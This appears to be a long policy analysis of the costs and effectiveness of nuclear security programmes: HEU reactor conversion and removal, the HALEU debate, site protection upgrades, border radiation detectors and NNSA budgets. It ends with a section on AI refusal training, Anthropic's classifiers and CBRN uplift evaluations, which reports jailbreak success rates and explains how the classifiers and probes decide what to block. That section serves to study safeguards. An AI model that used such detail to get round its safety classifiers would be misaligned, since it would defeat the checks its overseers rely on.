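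Downblending means mixing HEU with uranium of much lower enrichment, such as the depleted uranium left over from enrichment plants. A thief would need an enrichment plant to reverse this, so few security measures against nuclear terrorism are harder to undo. A government with such a plant could reverse it, which is why the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) cautions that conversion does not altogether eliminate the risk of proliferation.

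### What has the work achieved?

Between 1978 and the end of fiscal 2025, NNSA and its predecessors converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 HEU-fuelled research reactors and isotope plants. These include every major producer of molybdenum-99, a widely used medical isotope. World Nuclear News reports that programmes supported by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have removed almost 3,500 kilograms of HEU from research reactor sites, about 140 times the IAEA's 25-kilogram planning quantity for one device.

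The figure of 111 overstates the number of reactors converted. At 109, NNSA's list consisted of 104 reactors and five isotope plants, and it includes reactors that closed. World Nuclear News counts only 71 reactors converted since 1978. The two counts may be from different dates, but they suggest that about a third of the reactors on NNSA's list shut down instead of converting. Some of those were old and would have closed without any American programme. Closing a reactor ends its demand for fresh HEU, but converted and closed reactors may still have HEU on site, according to *Facilities*, a database from the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

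Thieves probably favour the weakest sites, so the number of places with no HEU left is a better measure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, counts 30 countries, plus Taiwan, that have given up all their civilian HEU. Many of the early sites seem to have been weak. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research Reactors Fueled by Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU)* (2004) reported that more than 100 HEU-fuelled research reactors were still running, many of them in academic or industrial settings with inadequate security. Used fuel in storage was often no safer, because it was not radioactive enough to deter a thief.

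Nobody has measured how much removing the uranium and converting the reactors lowered the risk of an attack. Any estimate would need the probability that someone would otherwise have stolen material from those sites, and no record provides it. The case for this work is that these sites were among the easier places to steal material from, which seems a strong argument by the standards of this field.

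### How much is left, and where?

In early 2016, 74 civilian research reactors still used HEU, had it on site or planned to start using it, according to *HEU ‘Minimisation Programme’ Is Needed On Worldwide Scale, Says Report* (Dalton, 2016). NNSA has since added up to twenty reactors to its list, and subtracting these leaves a number that is probably in the fifties today. This estimate is rough because the two lists use different definitions and new reactors have opened.

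According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of a 2016 National Academies study, Russia had more than 40 percent of the world's HEU-fuelled research reactors, and the obstacles to converting them were partly non-technical. The United States has six such reactors. Belgium, France and Germany each have a high-performance reactor that needs a new fuel before it can be converted. China is adding HEU-fuelled reactors. An industry source told IPFM that the second of two new Chinese units runs on Russian HEU, as the first is generally understood to do.

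The amount of material is harder to total. IPFM estimates that there are 140 tonnes of unirradiated HEU outside weapons programmes, but this includes reserves for naval reactors and American material waiting for downblending. The roughly 4 tonnes in countries without nuclear weapons are all under international safeguards, but these inspections are meant to detect governments diverting material and do not prevent theft.

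France has by far the largest declared civilian stock of highly enriched uranium that IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) describes in detail. It held 5,363 kilograms at the end of 2024, 3,749 kilograms of it unirradiated. Only 10 kilograms of the unirradiated material was at civil reactor sites, and about 3,200 kilograms was at research facilities. Germany declared about 1.4 tonnes, two-thirds of it in stored used fuel. Britain has about half a tonne. In 2016 the United States had 20 tonnes set aside for research reactors, and the National Academies wanted the government to downblend it.

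So most of what remains is in rich countries or nuclear-armed ones. France's declared stock fell by only 6 kilograms in a year.

### Why $4.6 million per kilogram is misleading

In fiscal 2027 NNSA plans to remove, or confirm the disposition of, 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material from partner countries. Its $68.9 million request comes to about $4.6 million per kilogram. The previous year's request was $61 million for 20 kilograms (Department of Energy, 2025), or about $3.1 million per kilogram, so requested funding per kilogram rose by about half in one year.

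Dividing the whole budget line by those 15 kilograms includes a lot of money meant for other work. NNSA will send Norway a mobile system that melts HEU together with other material, so that the country can dispose of its remaining stock at home, and will develop a second, modular version for other countries. It also wants to buy casks, a crane and special containers for removing used fuel at short notice. Some of this spending is one-off, and NNSA expects the budget line to fall back to $49.6 million in fiscal 2028.

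The line also pays for two mobile facilities, one for uranium and one for plutonium, whose crews train with the US military to pack up material in dangerous places. In most years they remove nothing. As an invented example, suppose readiness costs $20 million a year and the crews go out once in twenty years, to a collapsing state that holds 400 kilograms. The cost over the whole period is then $1 million per kilogram, but the cost per kilogram calculated for any of the other nineteen years alone would be infinite.

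Even a clean figure for shipping costs would be a poor guide to risk. The conversion line includes money to downblend "hundreds of kg" of surplus American HEU. If that means at least 200 kilograms, the cost is under $600,000 per kilogram even if the entire $117.8 million is charged to it, which would make downblending at home look about eight times as cost-effective as removal abroad. But surplus HEU in the American weapons complex already has some of the heaviest protection in the world, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recalls that an unarmed 82-year-old nun led a break-in at one of these sites. NNSA says the downblending is meant to reduce operating risk in deteriorating buildings, which is worthwhile but has little to do with terrorists.

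Fifteen kilograms is less than the IAEA's planning quantity for a uranium device, and NNSA plans removals across Asia, the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, so some of these sites may hold too little for a bomb. But a thief could combine material from several small thefts, and once the last few kilograms leave a country, nobody has to guard or inspect them there. Whether removing the 15 kilograms is good value depends on which sites it comes from and what stays behind, and NNSA does not publish either.

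### The hardest reactors

All six American reactors still to be converted are high-performance reactors, which need a more intense supply of neutrons than any approved low-enriched fuel can provide. *Advances in Research and Test Reactor Plate Stability for LEU Conversion* (Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2024) lists two run by universities (the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Missouri), one run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and three at national laboratories: the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge, and the Advanced Test Reactor and its companion critical assembly in Idaho.

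Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money* (2016) reported that the Department of Energy expected to finish these conversions in 2032. Nearly a decade of fuel development remained before work on the reactors could begin. By late 2024, engineers had completed preliminary designs for fuel elements made from a uranium-molybdenum alloy. NNSA says the alloy is in the final stage of demonstration before an application for approval.

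The programme then nearly ended when NNSA requested no new money for fiscal 2026 to convert the six reactors, citing higher-priority national security work, and planned to close the project down with leftover funds. Congress gave the conversion line $143.2 million instead of the $63.4 million requested, and NNSA is spending the extra on the reactors through fiscal 2027. The work has continued, and NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) announced two days of talks in June 2026 between the nuclear regulator and NNSA on approving the fuel for the MIT, Missouri and standards institute reactors.

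The attempted cancellation gives a rough idea of the cost. NNSA attributed the whole proposed cut of about $80 million to ending this programme, so the programme was receiving more than half of the conversion budget line. Another ten years of work at that rate would cost $800 million more, or about $130 million per reactor. The true figure could be well above or below this, since the costs of fuel testing and factory construction vary from year to year.

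The break-even formula shows how much risk this would have to remove. The calculation assumes that an attack costs $4 trillion, that a conversion or removal lowers the yearly risk forever, and that future costs and benefits are discounted at 5 percent a year. For the six reactors, it also assumes no benefit until the ten years are over.

| Yearly probability of an attack | Break-even cut, 2027 removal line ($68.9 million once) | Break-even cut, six US reactors ($80 million a year for ten years) |
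|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (Bunn) | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| 0.5% (Weinzierl) | 0.02% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% (1 percent per decade) | 0.09% | 1.3% |

Spending on uranium removal easily meets the cost-effectiveness threshold if it empties even one weak site. If the world had 500 equally risky sites, and theft made up 65 percent of the acquisition risk, as in Bunn's example, emptying one site would lower the total acquisition risk by 0.13 percent, which is enough in every row of the table.

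The case for converting the six reactors is much less clear. Physics Today notes that research reactors, particularly at universities, are lightly guarded compared with weapons facilities, and that their fuel can be up to 93 percent U-235. This makes the case fairly good for MIT and Missouri, but weaker for the three reactors inside national laboratories, which would probably need guards anyway. And if terrorists know that another country's reactor is an easier target, converting all six might not change their chances at all.

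As a cheaper interim step, the 2016 National Academies study recommended that American operators look into running their reactors on an existing, proven type of fuel at the lowest workable enrichment, without waiting for the new alloy. European operators had done calculations that supported this for their own reactors, but American operators had not done any for theirs. A partial reduction in enrichment this decade might be worth more than a complete one in the late 2030s, though the fuel would probably still count as HEU.

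### How permanent is the reduction?

HEU kept at a site needs guards every day, and a government can stop paying them. HEU that has left a country does not return unless someone sends it back, so it is fair to call removal permanent for a given batch of material at a given site, but less fair to call the reduction in global risk permanent.

Removing uranium from a site doesn't eliminate it; somebody still has to downblend or dispose of it. Until then, the reduction in risk depends on how much more secure the new site is than the old one. The reduction is large when the uranium moves from a university campus to an American weapons site, but small when it comes from a well-guarded laboratory in a rich country. New demand can also offset earlier removals, as it has with the Chinese units fuelled with Russian HEU.

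Used fuel is dangerous to steal while it is intensely radioactive, and extracting the uranium would also take chemical processing. But the fuel becomes less radioactive over time, so a removal that prevents little theft this year may prevent more in thirty years, when the fuel is easier to handle and the reactor's staff are long gone. Counting only this year's risk would therefore undervalue the removal, although an estimate that treats all HEU as equally attractive to thieves would overvalue it.

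### Does HALEU bring the risk back?

Conversion usually replaces HEU with HALEU, so its value depends on how much harder it is to make a bomb from HALEU. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), whose *Science* article set off the dispute over HALEU, trace how 20 percent enrichment became the dividing line between the two. American officials in the 1950s already considered uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent significant for weapons if there was enough of it. Later security rules still exempted uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, whatever the quantity. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues think one was that HALEU was rare and mostly in research reactors. A single research reactor held too little to matter, and regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several were implausible.

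That reasoning still supports conversion, because replacing a research reactor's HEU with a similar amount of HALEU makes the fuel much less useful to a thief. Nothing in the article suggests otherwise.

They worry about advanced power reactors, many of which would each hold far more. They want regulators to limit power reactor fuel to below 10 to 12 percent U-235, or to protect large quantities of HALEU as strictly as HEU. Current rules put HALEU in Category II at most, where the aim is to detect a theft early. Category I, which covers bomb quantities of HEU and plutonium, requires operators to prevent theft. Lyman has since argued for a Category I threshold in more detail.

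Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find the weapons argument unconvincing in several respects. They also object that a limit should come from weighing risks against benefits, and that Kemp and colleagues almost entirely neglected the harm a lower limit would do to useful technology. Kemp and colleagues do mention cost, but say only that many designs could go ahead with modest economic consequences. The American Nuclear Society (2024) also objected. It represents more than 10,000 people in nuclear science and technology, some of whom presumably have a professional stake in these reactors. Kemp and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest at the Department of Energy, which pays for much of the HALEU industry, so they asked for an independent review of any government study.

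In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, replied that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reported that NNSA was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies. No such study seems to have come out yet. Without one, the public cannot settle the technical question, because the most relevant evidence is classified.

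The critics probably have the stronger case on terrorism for now. Much of the *Science* article concerns governments, which could keep a large stock of HALEU and turn to weapons at short notice. A terrorist group would have to steal, move and hide much more material than with HEU, and still build a device that is harder to make. But Kemp and colleagues also argue that controlling materials that once seemed marginal has become more important because information and computer tools for weapons design have spread. Their argument will be stronger if AI models add to that spread.

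The dispute bears directly on NNSA's budget because the budget line for reactor conversion now also funds fuel for the power reactor industry. In fiscal 2027 it will pay for up to 1.5 tonnes of HALEU oxide for advanced reactors. By the end of that year, NNSA expects to have made available more than 7 of the 11.7 tonnes it has promised. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes the largest international uranium shipment in the history of the agency's minimization office, which brought 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed Japanese facility to the United States in March 2026. NNSA presents the shipment mainly as a source of fuel for American companies.

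Downblending surplus HEU for such customers lowers the risk per kilogram, but may also move the uranium from a weapons site with Category I protection to commercial sites with Category II. If Kemp and colleagues are right, the weaker protection could outweigh the lower risk per kilogram. Stricter protection would cost the reactor companies more than it would cost NNSA, and would be cheapest if decided on before the companies finish their designs.

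### Are returns diminishing?

The number of conversions and shutdowns per year has fallen considerably. Dalton's article gives more than 90 by early 2016, of which more than 26 came after the start of 2009. NNSA's count was 108 when it announced the Kindai agreement and 111 three years later. IPFM's *Conversion of the last HEU research reactor in Japan* (2022) dates the agreement to September 2022.

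| Period | Reactors and plants converted or shut | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 2008 | About 65 | 2 |
| 2009 to early 2016 | More than 26 | Nearly 4 |
| Early 2016 to September 2022 | Up to 18 | Under 3 |
| September 2022 to September 2025 | 3 | 1 |

The first three rows are approximate because the 2016 count may have left out isotope plants. If anything, the last row overstates progress, because NNSA counted the first Kyoto core as its 110th conversion and the other two as its 111th, although all three are in the same facility.

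Removals have slowed too. At 15 kilograms a year, it would take more than 230 years to remove another 3,500 kilograms, the amount removed so far, and about as long to clear the 4 tonnes in countries without nuclear weapons. Spending has not fallen in proportion. The budget line for conversion received $166.7 million in fiscal 2024, and NNSA expects to request $138.4 million for fiscal 2031.

Returns on reactor conversion are very probably diminishing, in risk removed as well as in reactors converted. A hard conversion at a badly guarded reactor could remove as much risk as ten easy ones, but the remaining sites mostly don't seem to fit that description. The technically difficult ones are mostly in the United States and western Europe. The largest group is in Russia, which has been withdrawing from nuclear cooperation with Washington and formally left a joint plutonium disposal agreement in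 October 2025. The evidence on uranium removal is thinner, because so much depends on a few sites that NNSA does not name.

More money might not speed up reactor conversion much. Physics Today's headline attributed the delay to time, since fuel samples have to stay in a test reactor for the full test. Senator Dianne Feinstein blamed funding cuts for a five-year delay, to 2035, in securing and converting reactors worldwide. Both explanations can be true, because a funding gap can break up the team that runs an irradiation test, even though extra money cannot shorten the test itself.

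This is also the best argument for finishing the American programme. NNSA cannot recover what it has already spent on the new fuel, so the choice depends only on the remaining cost and what the fuel would make possible. The same development effort, with European partners, is meant to supply the reactors in Belgium, France and Germany. Stopping just before approval would save perhaps $80 million a year but leave up to nine reactors on HEU, with no replacement fuel for any government that later wanted to convert.

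## What do better guarding, accounting and smuggling detection buy?

Governments will have to guard the fissile material they cannot remove, probably for decades, and in that time equipment wears out and experienced staff leave. NNSA helps other countries protect their material and catch smugglers if that protection fails.

### What an upgrade consists of

By far the largest programme of material protection upgrades took place in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what the United States paid for there. Physical protection included fences, cameras and metal doors for storage rooms. Material control included seals that show whether someone has opened a container, and badges that keep unauthorised staff out. Material accounting included instruments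 that measure uranium and plutonium, and databases that record how much each building holds.

According to GAO's 2001 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, these systems detect attempts at theft, delay the thieves and help guards respond. Each function depends on the others, since a door that holds for five minutes achieves little if the guards take ten to arrive. One of the last American projects in Russia would have spent $1 million to move a guard building so that guards could respond faster, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing the agreement.

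Accounting works mainly against insiders, who may have permission to handle the material and don't need to break in. *Securing the Bomb 2010* (Bunn, 2010) reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of HEU or plutonium whose circumstances are known. Almost all known thefts were from plants that process material in bulk, where an employee might take a little at a time. Yet accounting in Russia had improved more slowly than fences had. Some sites had paper records for hundreds or thousands of containers but had never measured the contents of all of them.

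### How do officials know whether it works?

The benefit of better security depends on which attackers a site has to stop. Security planners describe these attackers in a "design basis threat". In 2001, GAO reported that the American-funded systems in Russia were meant to stop individual employees or a small group of criminals. A site that met that standard could easily fail the one Bunn wanted for every site in the world, which was to withstand a well-placed insider working with a modest group of well-armed, well-trained outsiders who could split into more than one team.

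Bunn also distinguishes between a programme's inputs (such as its budget), its outputs (such as the number of buildings with new equipment) and its outcomes (the fall in risk). NNSA mostly reported outputs, and some of its counts were generous. GAO found in 2007 that the Department of Energy counted a building as "secured" once it had received limited upgrades, even if the department planned more extensive ones.

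The best evidence comes from realistic tests of security systems. In the United States, mock attackers, sometimes armed with laser-tag weapons, have often exposed serious weaknesses in systems that looked good on paper. Bunn knew of no comparable results for sites in the former Soviet Union. Without them, the number of upgraded buildings shows only that work was done. It is reasonable to think the upgrades made theft harder, but we cannot say by how much.

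Security also depends heavily on how well the staff do their jobs, which training might improve but new fences do not. At one Russian site with American equipment, visiting auditors found the gate to the central storage facility wide open and unattended. The security chief of a large plutonium and HEU plant reported in 2003 that guards there routinely patrolled with unloaded guns.

### What did the work in Russia cost and achieve?

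By the end of fiscal 2006, NNSA had spent roughly $1.3 billion on nuclear material security in Russia and completed upgrades at 139 buildings, or nearly $10 million per building. Nearly $500 million of that paid for training, new regulations and similar work, so the equipment cost about $6 million per building. The Departments of Energy and Defense spent just under $800 million more on 62 nuclear warhead sites, or about $13 million each. By the end of fiscal 2009, upgrades covered 210 of the roughly 250 buildings in the former Soviet Union that held HEU or plutonium.

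In the 1990s, some Russian sites had gaping holes in their fences and no detector to pick up bomb material carried out in a briefcase. Some guards left their posts to look for food. These failings were gone by 2010, and Bunn judged that the risk of theft in Russia had fallen to a fraction of what it had been a decade earlier. He attributed the fall partly to the security upgrades and partly to a recovered economy, a stronger security service, and the war in Chechnya, which had weakened the rebels most likely to attack a nuclear site.

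Nobody can say how much risk each dollar removed, but the upgrades did not need to remove much to break even. If they last fifteen years, $2.1 billion at 5 percent interest works out at about $200 million a year. At Weinzierl's fairly low attack probability of 0.5 percent a year and a loss of $4 trillion, the expected loss is $20 billion a year, so the spending pays for itself if it removes 1 percent of the world's risk. Russia had the largest stock of fissile material in the world and some of the worst security, so the early upgrades very probably removed at least that much.

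It is harder to establish whether Russia has maintained them. American teams rated 25 sites on seven aspects of sustainability, including staff training, maintenance, performance testing and whether the site knew what its security system cost to run. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. But many sites still had some low ratings, and some of the early cameras and monitoring equipment had become obsolete.

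Russia ended nearly all of the cooperation in December 2014. At one site, contractors had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors, and the Americans could not return to check whether the work was completed. Experts outside government told GAO that Russian sites had probably maintained their defences against outsiders but were unlikely to be protecting adequately against insiders. They also doubted that Russian funding had fully replaced the American money. If they are right, the part of the investment that lasted protects against theft by outsiders, which is less common than theft by insiders.

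### What would it cost to secure everything?

Bunn used the Russian figures to estimate the cost of bringing every site and transport operation in the world to a similar level of security. He put the initial capital cost at $4 billion to $8 billion, or $10 billion or less with a bigger effort to consolidate material at fewer sites. The countries that own the material would pay much of this. He noted that the total was under 2 percent of one year's American defence budget.

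Bunn says the estimate is only an order of magnitude. He extrapolated from Russia, and construction in Japan or Belgium presumably costs more. The estimate also leaves out guards, regulators and other running costs. Bunn thought effective security would cost many large facilities 2 to 3 percent of their operating budgets, but a small research reactor with little income might not be able to afford it.

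Breaking even is harder for a worldwide programme than for one in Russia alone. At the upper figure of $8 billion, with equipment that lasts fifteen years, the worldwide programme costs about $770 million a year, excluding guards' pay. With Bunn's 3.4 percent yearly probability of an attack, it breaks even if it removes 0.6 percent of the risk. The break-even share rises to 4 percent with Weinzierl's probability, and to 19 percent if the chance of an attack is 1 percent per decade. A programme that secured every site would surely remove more than that, since theft accounts for most of the acquisition risk in Bunn's model. But thieves tend to seek out the weakest site, so a programme that secured most sites and missed the worst ones might not.

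Governments have also carried out much of this work since 2010, so the next dollar probably buys less than these figures suggest.

### Stop the theft or catch the smuggler?

Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, argues that governments can do the most to prevent nuclear terrorism before anyone steals the material. The uranium or plutonium for a bomb would fit in a suitcase, so once it leaves its site it "could be anywhere", and he says finding it becomes a thousand times harder. Past seizures support his argument. As of 2010, only one seizure of stolen material had reportedly involved one of the radiation detectors that governments were installing around the world. The others came from police and intelligence work, often because a plotter or someone the plotters approached informed the authorities.

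This is a strong argument for securing a badly guarded site before buying detectors, but it doesn't show that source security is always the better purchase. Equal percentage cuts at either stage are worth about the same, so the choice depends on what each costs, and a well-guarded site may be expensive to improve further.

Interdiction (stopping material on the move) also helps where better guarding cannot, because it can catch material from sites whose owners refuse all outside help and material already stolen. More stolen material may be in circulation than anyone knows, since owners rarely noticed the thefts that later came to light.

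### Are better radiation detectors worth buying?

*Is Better Nuclear Weapon Detection Capability Justified?* (Bakir and von Winterfeldt, 2011) quantitatively compares five ways of equipping American ports and land crossings with radiation portal monitors over ten years. These monitors are large fixed detectors that trucks and shipping containers pass through. Ordinary ones are poor at detecting shielded HEU and cannot tell dangerous material from harmless radioactive cargo, so they raise many false alarms. The US Department of Homeland Security wanted to buy advanced monitors that could identify the material.

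They used a decision tree, which follows each option through a series of chance events. They assume that, without new monitors, there is a 20 percent chance per decade that terrorists try to bring a weapon through an official entry point. Three-quarters of attempts involve a dirty bomb and a quarter involve a nuclear bomb, which is equally likely to contain HEU or plutonium. If inspectors miss a nuclear bomb, it goes off successfully a quarter of the time. A successful explosion kills 150,000 people and does $2 trillion of economic damage, for a total loss of $2.75 trillion when each life is valued at $5 million. Their inputs imply a chance of about 0.7 percent per decade of a nuclear explosion by this route, which is low compared with other estimates in this field.

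Each option then has an expected total cost, which includes equipment, false alarms and the average damage from attacks. Bakir and von Winterfeldt give the totals for the best and worst options, and the other three can be calculated from their inputs.

| Option | Ten-year cost of monitors | Chance of detecting an HEU bomb | Attempts deterred | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new monitors | $0.3 billion | 25% | 0% | $24.22 billion |
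| More ordinary monitors | $1.2 billion | 30% | 10% | $19.7 billion |
| Advanced monitors for second inspections only | $2.2 billion | 33% | 15% | $19.25 billion |
| Advanced monitors also for first inspections at busy ports | $3.1 billion | 35% | 15% | $19.3 billion |
| Advanced monitors everywhere | $4.7 billion | 35% | 20% | $19.9 billion |

The best option is to inspect each container first with ordinary monitors and recheck any that set off an alarm with advanced ones. It beats buying nothing by about $5 billion. Most of that gain comes from adding ordinary monitors. Moving from ordinary monitors to the best option costs another $1 billion and adds only about $0.4 billion to the gain.

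Even the $0.4 billion depends on a guess about deterrence. Bakir and von Winterfeldt say that there is no way to estimate how many terrorists a monitor would deter, and they assume low values. Ordinary monitors would be the better purchase if advanced ones deterred no more attempts, or if the chance of an attempt were 5 percent per decade instead of 20. Ordinary monitors were also the better purchase in a separate test, which assumed that advanced monitors were no better at detecting HEU, as early field trials had suggested.

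Additional ordinary monitors look like a fairly good purchase on these assumptions. Even with no deterrent effect, they would be worth buying if the chance of an attempt exceeded about 5 percent per decade. But the detection probabilities are rough judgements too, and the study covers only official entry points. Terrorists who avoid a port because of its monitors might take another route, and the model would wrongly count them as deterred.

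That concern has also affected NNSA's work abroad. The Department of Energy says in its fiscal 2027 budget request that most seizures of nuclear and radioactive material happen between official border points or inside a country, during targeted operations and police investigations. NNSA therefore now favours giving selected foreign police forces detection equipment for this work. The equipment typically costs 20 percent as much as deploying portal monitors and is cheaper to maintain.

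At that price, the equipment needs to remove only a fifth as much risk per deployment as a portal monitor to be as cost-effective, and the record of seizures suggests that it could do better. But NNSA does not publish an estimate of the risk removed. It credits its smuggling programme with helping partners intercept dozens of radioactive sources and hundreds of kilograms of nuclear material, without saying how much of that material was usable in a bomb rather than, for example, natural uranium.

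### Is the budget shrinking?

NNSA is requesting much less money for both kinds of work in fiscal 2027 than Congress provided for 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2028 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Nuclear Security | 64.7 | 86.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence | 181.3 | 181.3 | 136.5 | 139.2 |

NNSA says its lower request for 2027 is enough for all its planned priority work because Congress gave it more than it requested for 2026, and it will use that money to begin extra projects in 2026 and carry them out in 2027. This is a reasonable explanation for 2027, when the amount of work may fall less than new funding, but it doesn't explain the later years. NNSA plans to request only $66.0 million for nuclear security and $147.7 million for countering smuggling in 2031, by which time it will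 presumably have spent the extra money from 2026.

The budget line for smuggling is more than twice as large as the one for security at foreign sites, which is odd if governments have the most leverage at the source. This is partly because NNSA also works at the source by converting reactors and removing uranium, and expects host countries to pay more of the cost of guarding. But some of the $61.0 million for foreign sites goes towards preventing sabotage at power plants and helping American companies design reactors for export, which leaves less for preventing theft.

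Neither programme has to reduce the risk much to justify its cost. Using Weinzierl's probability of an attack, International Nuclear Security breaks even if it removes 0.3 percent of the risk each year, and the smuggling programme if it removes 0.7 percent. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent per decade, they have to remove 1.5 and 3.4 percent. 1.5 percent is still a low bar for protecting a few vulnerable sites, but 3.4 percent is not obviously low for detectors that miss most shielded HEU.

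### Where do the gaps remain?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also commissioned Bunn's 2010 report, publishes an index of countries' nuclear security. In *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025), Scott Roecker, one of the organisation's vice presidents, writes that attention to nuclear security is at its lowest point in decades. Heads of state discussed it at summits from 2010 to 2016, but it has since passed to lower levels of government. For the first time, the latest index shows conditions deteriorating in the countries with the most material and facilities to protect.

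Roecker attributes the lower scores to growing stocks of separated plutonium, less openness between countries, and more violence and instability, none of which means that guards have become worse at their jobs. Stalled progress on insider threats and security culture is more direct evidence of a gap, and it matches what GAO heard about Russia.

One of Roecker's cases shows why insiders are difficult to stop. Ethan Melzer, a US Army private who belonged to a violent extremist group, passed details about the guards at a military base in Turkey to its members in 2020, to help them attack his own unit. The base reportedly houses American nuclear weapons. Melzer had joined the army to advance the group's aims. Many screening programmes look for worrying changes in an employee's behaviour, which are less likely to appear in someone who had that purpose from the start.

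Attacks from outside have also become more sophisticated. When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, it used drones to disable surveillance towers, communications stations and remote-controlled guns before its fighters broke through the border fence. The same tactic could leave a nuclear site much less able to detect intruders and call for help, with only doors and walls to delay them. Sites with security plans designed in the 1990s to stop a small group of criminals may need new ones. However, Hamas had years to prepare and the support of a government, and few groups that want a nuclear bomb have either.

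Roecker also lists closer ties between governments and armed groups, the spread of nuclear power to new countries, and AI as reasons for concern. The assessment doesn't estimate how much any of them raises the risk, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative exists to draw attention to such dangers. The assessment is more useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses than for measuring them.

### Where money cannot buy access

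Some gaps would remain even with an unlimited budget. Russia accepted a great deal of American help, but never at every site. In 2001 its secrecy rules were holding up work on several hundred tonnes of material, and in 2007 it was still denying access to two sites that GAO said held vast amounts. Since fiscal 2015, American law has largely prohibited NNSA from funding new security work in Russia unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. People GAO interviewed saw some room for technical exchanges and training, which would cost little and might help with insider threats, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since made even these much less likely.

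Pakistan takes American advice and equipment but, as of 2010, had not let American experts visit its nuclear sites or told them where the sites were. Its generals feared that the United States might try to seize the weapons. US agencies can also lack access to American material held abroad. Bradley and Tabirian (2015) reported in *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* that US agencies had not made a security visit in more than twenty years to 11 foreign sites with over 3,500 kilograms of American-origin HEU. That is about as much as international programmes have removed from research reactors in total.

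In these cases an hour of a senior official's time may be worth more than another million dollars. Bunn thought the key to securing material worldwide was convincing other governments that the threat was real, because governments that believed it would pay for most of the guards themselves. Persuading governments costs little money, but its results are even harder to measure than those of a fence.

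Iran is an extreme case. In 2010 Bunn considered theft there unlikely because Iran had only a few kilograms of HEU, all from foreign suppliers, and international inspectors were present at its main sites. By June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. NNSA's plans for fiscal 2027, drawn up after a second military operation in 2026, include helping the agency verify the "post-conflict status" of Iran's nuclear programme. Nobody can better protect or remove such a stock before establishing where all of it is. Inspectors need Iran's permission to do that, and NNSA cannot buy that permission with its security budget.

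## What do AI refusals, classifiers and nuclear evaluations cost, and how well do they work?

AI developers can change what their own models answer without anyone's permission, so AI information controls avoid the access problem that limits much of the work on fissile material. But their cost is hard to determine because companies publish percentages rather than dollars, and most of the good data covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

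### How the three controls work

Refusal training happens before a model's release. The developer collects requests the model should decline, along with examples of good replies, and adjusts the model's parameters until it usually declines. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives questions about producing biological weapons as an example of such requests. This training adds nothing to the cost of running the model, but it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In a test described in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with no protection beyond its training.

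Classifiers catch much of what refusal training misses. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language that might, for example, allow college chemistry homework but forbid help with making banned chemicals. It generates artificial conversations that follow or break the rules, trains the classifier on them, and chooses the score at which the classifier blocks a reply. Lowering that score catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent users. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent.

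*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, two-stage version. A small program called a probe scores each exchange using numbers the model already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, also a language model, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the exchange is flagged for refusal. Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged about 50 for refusal.

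Anthropic also checks for jailbreaks with slower, more powerful classifiers that do not have to run in real time. It exempts some users from blocking.

Nuclear evaluations help a developer decide whether there is anything to block. In the simplest kind, experts question the model and judge its answers. This can reveal dangerous answers, but it cannot establish uplift, because the person might have found the same information with a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding kind, which Amazon ran for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers gave non-experts a scenario and asked them to plan an attack. For the nuclear part, a non-expert could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. One group had only ordinary internet search,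 a second had the model, and a third planned without the model and then revised the plan with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The difference in grades is the uplift, which the study confirmed only for radiological weapons.

The nuclear scenario covered acquiring resources, moving them across a border and staying safe, but had no separate stage for building a device. It therefore tests whether a model can help with theft and smuggling more than whether it can replace the practical skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi consider so important.

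### The classifier that Anthropic and NNSA built

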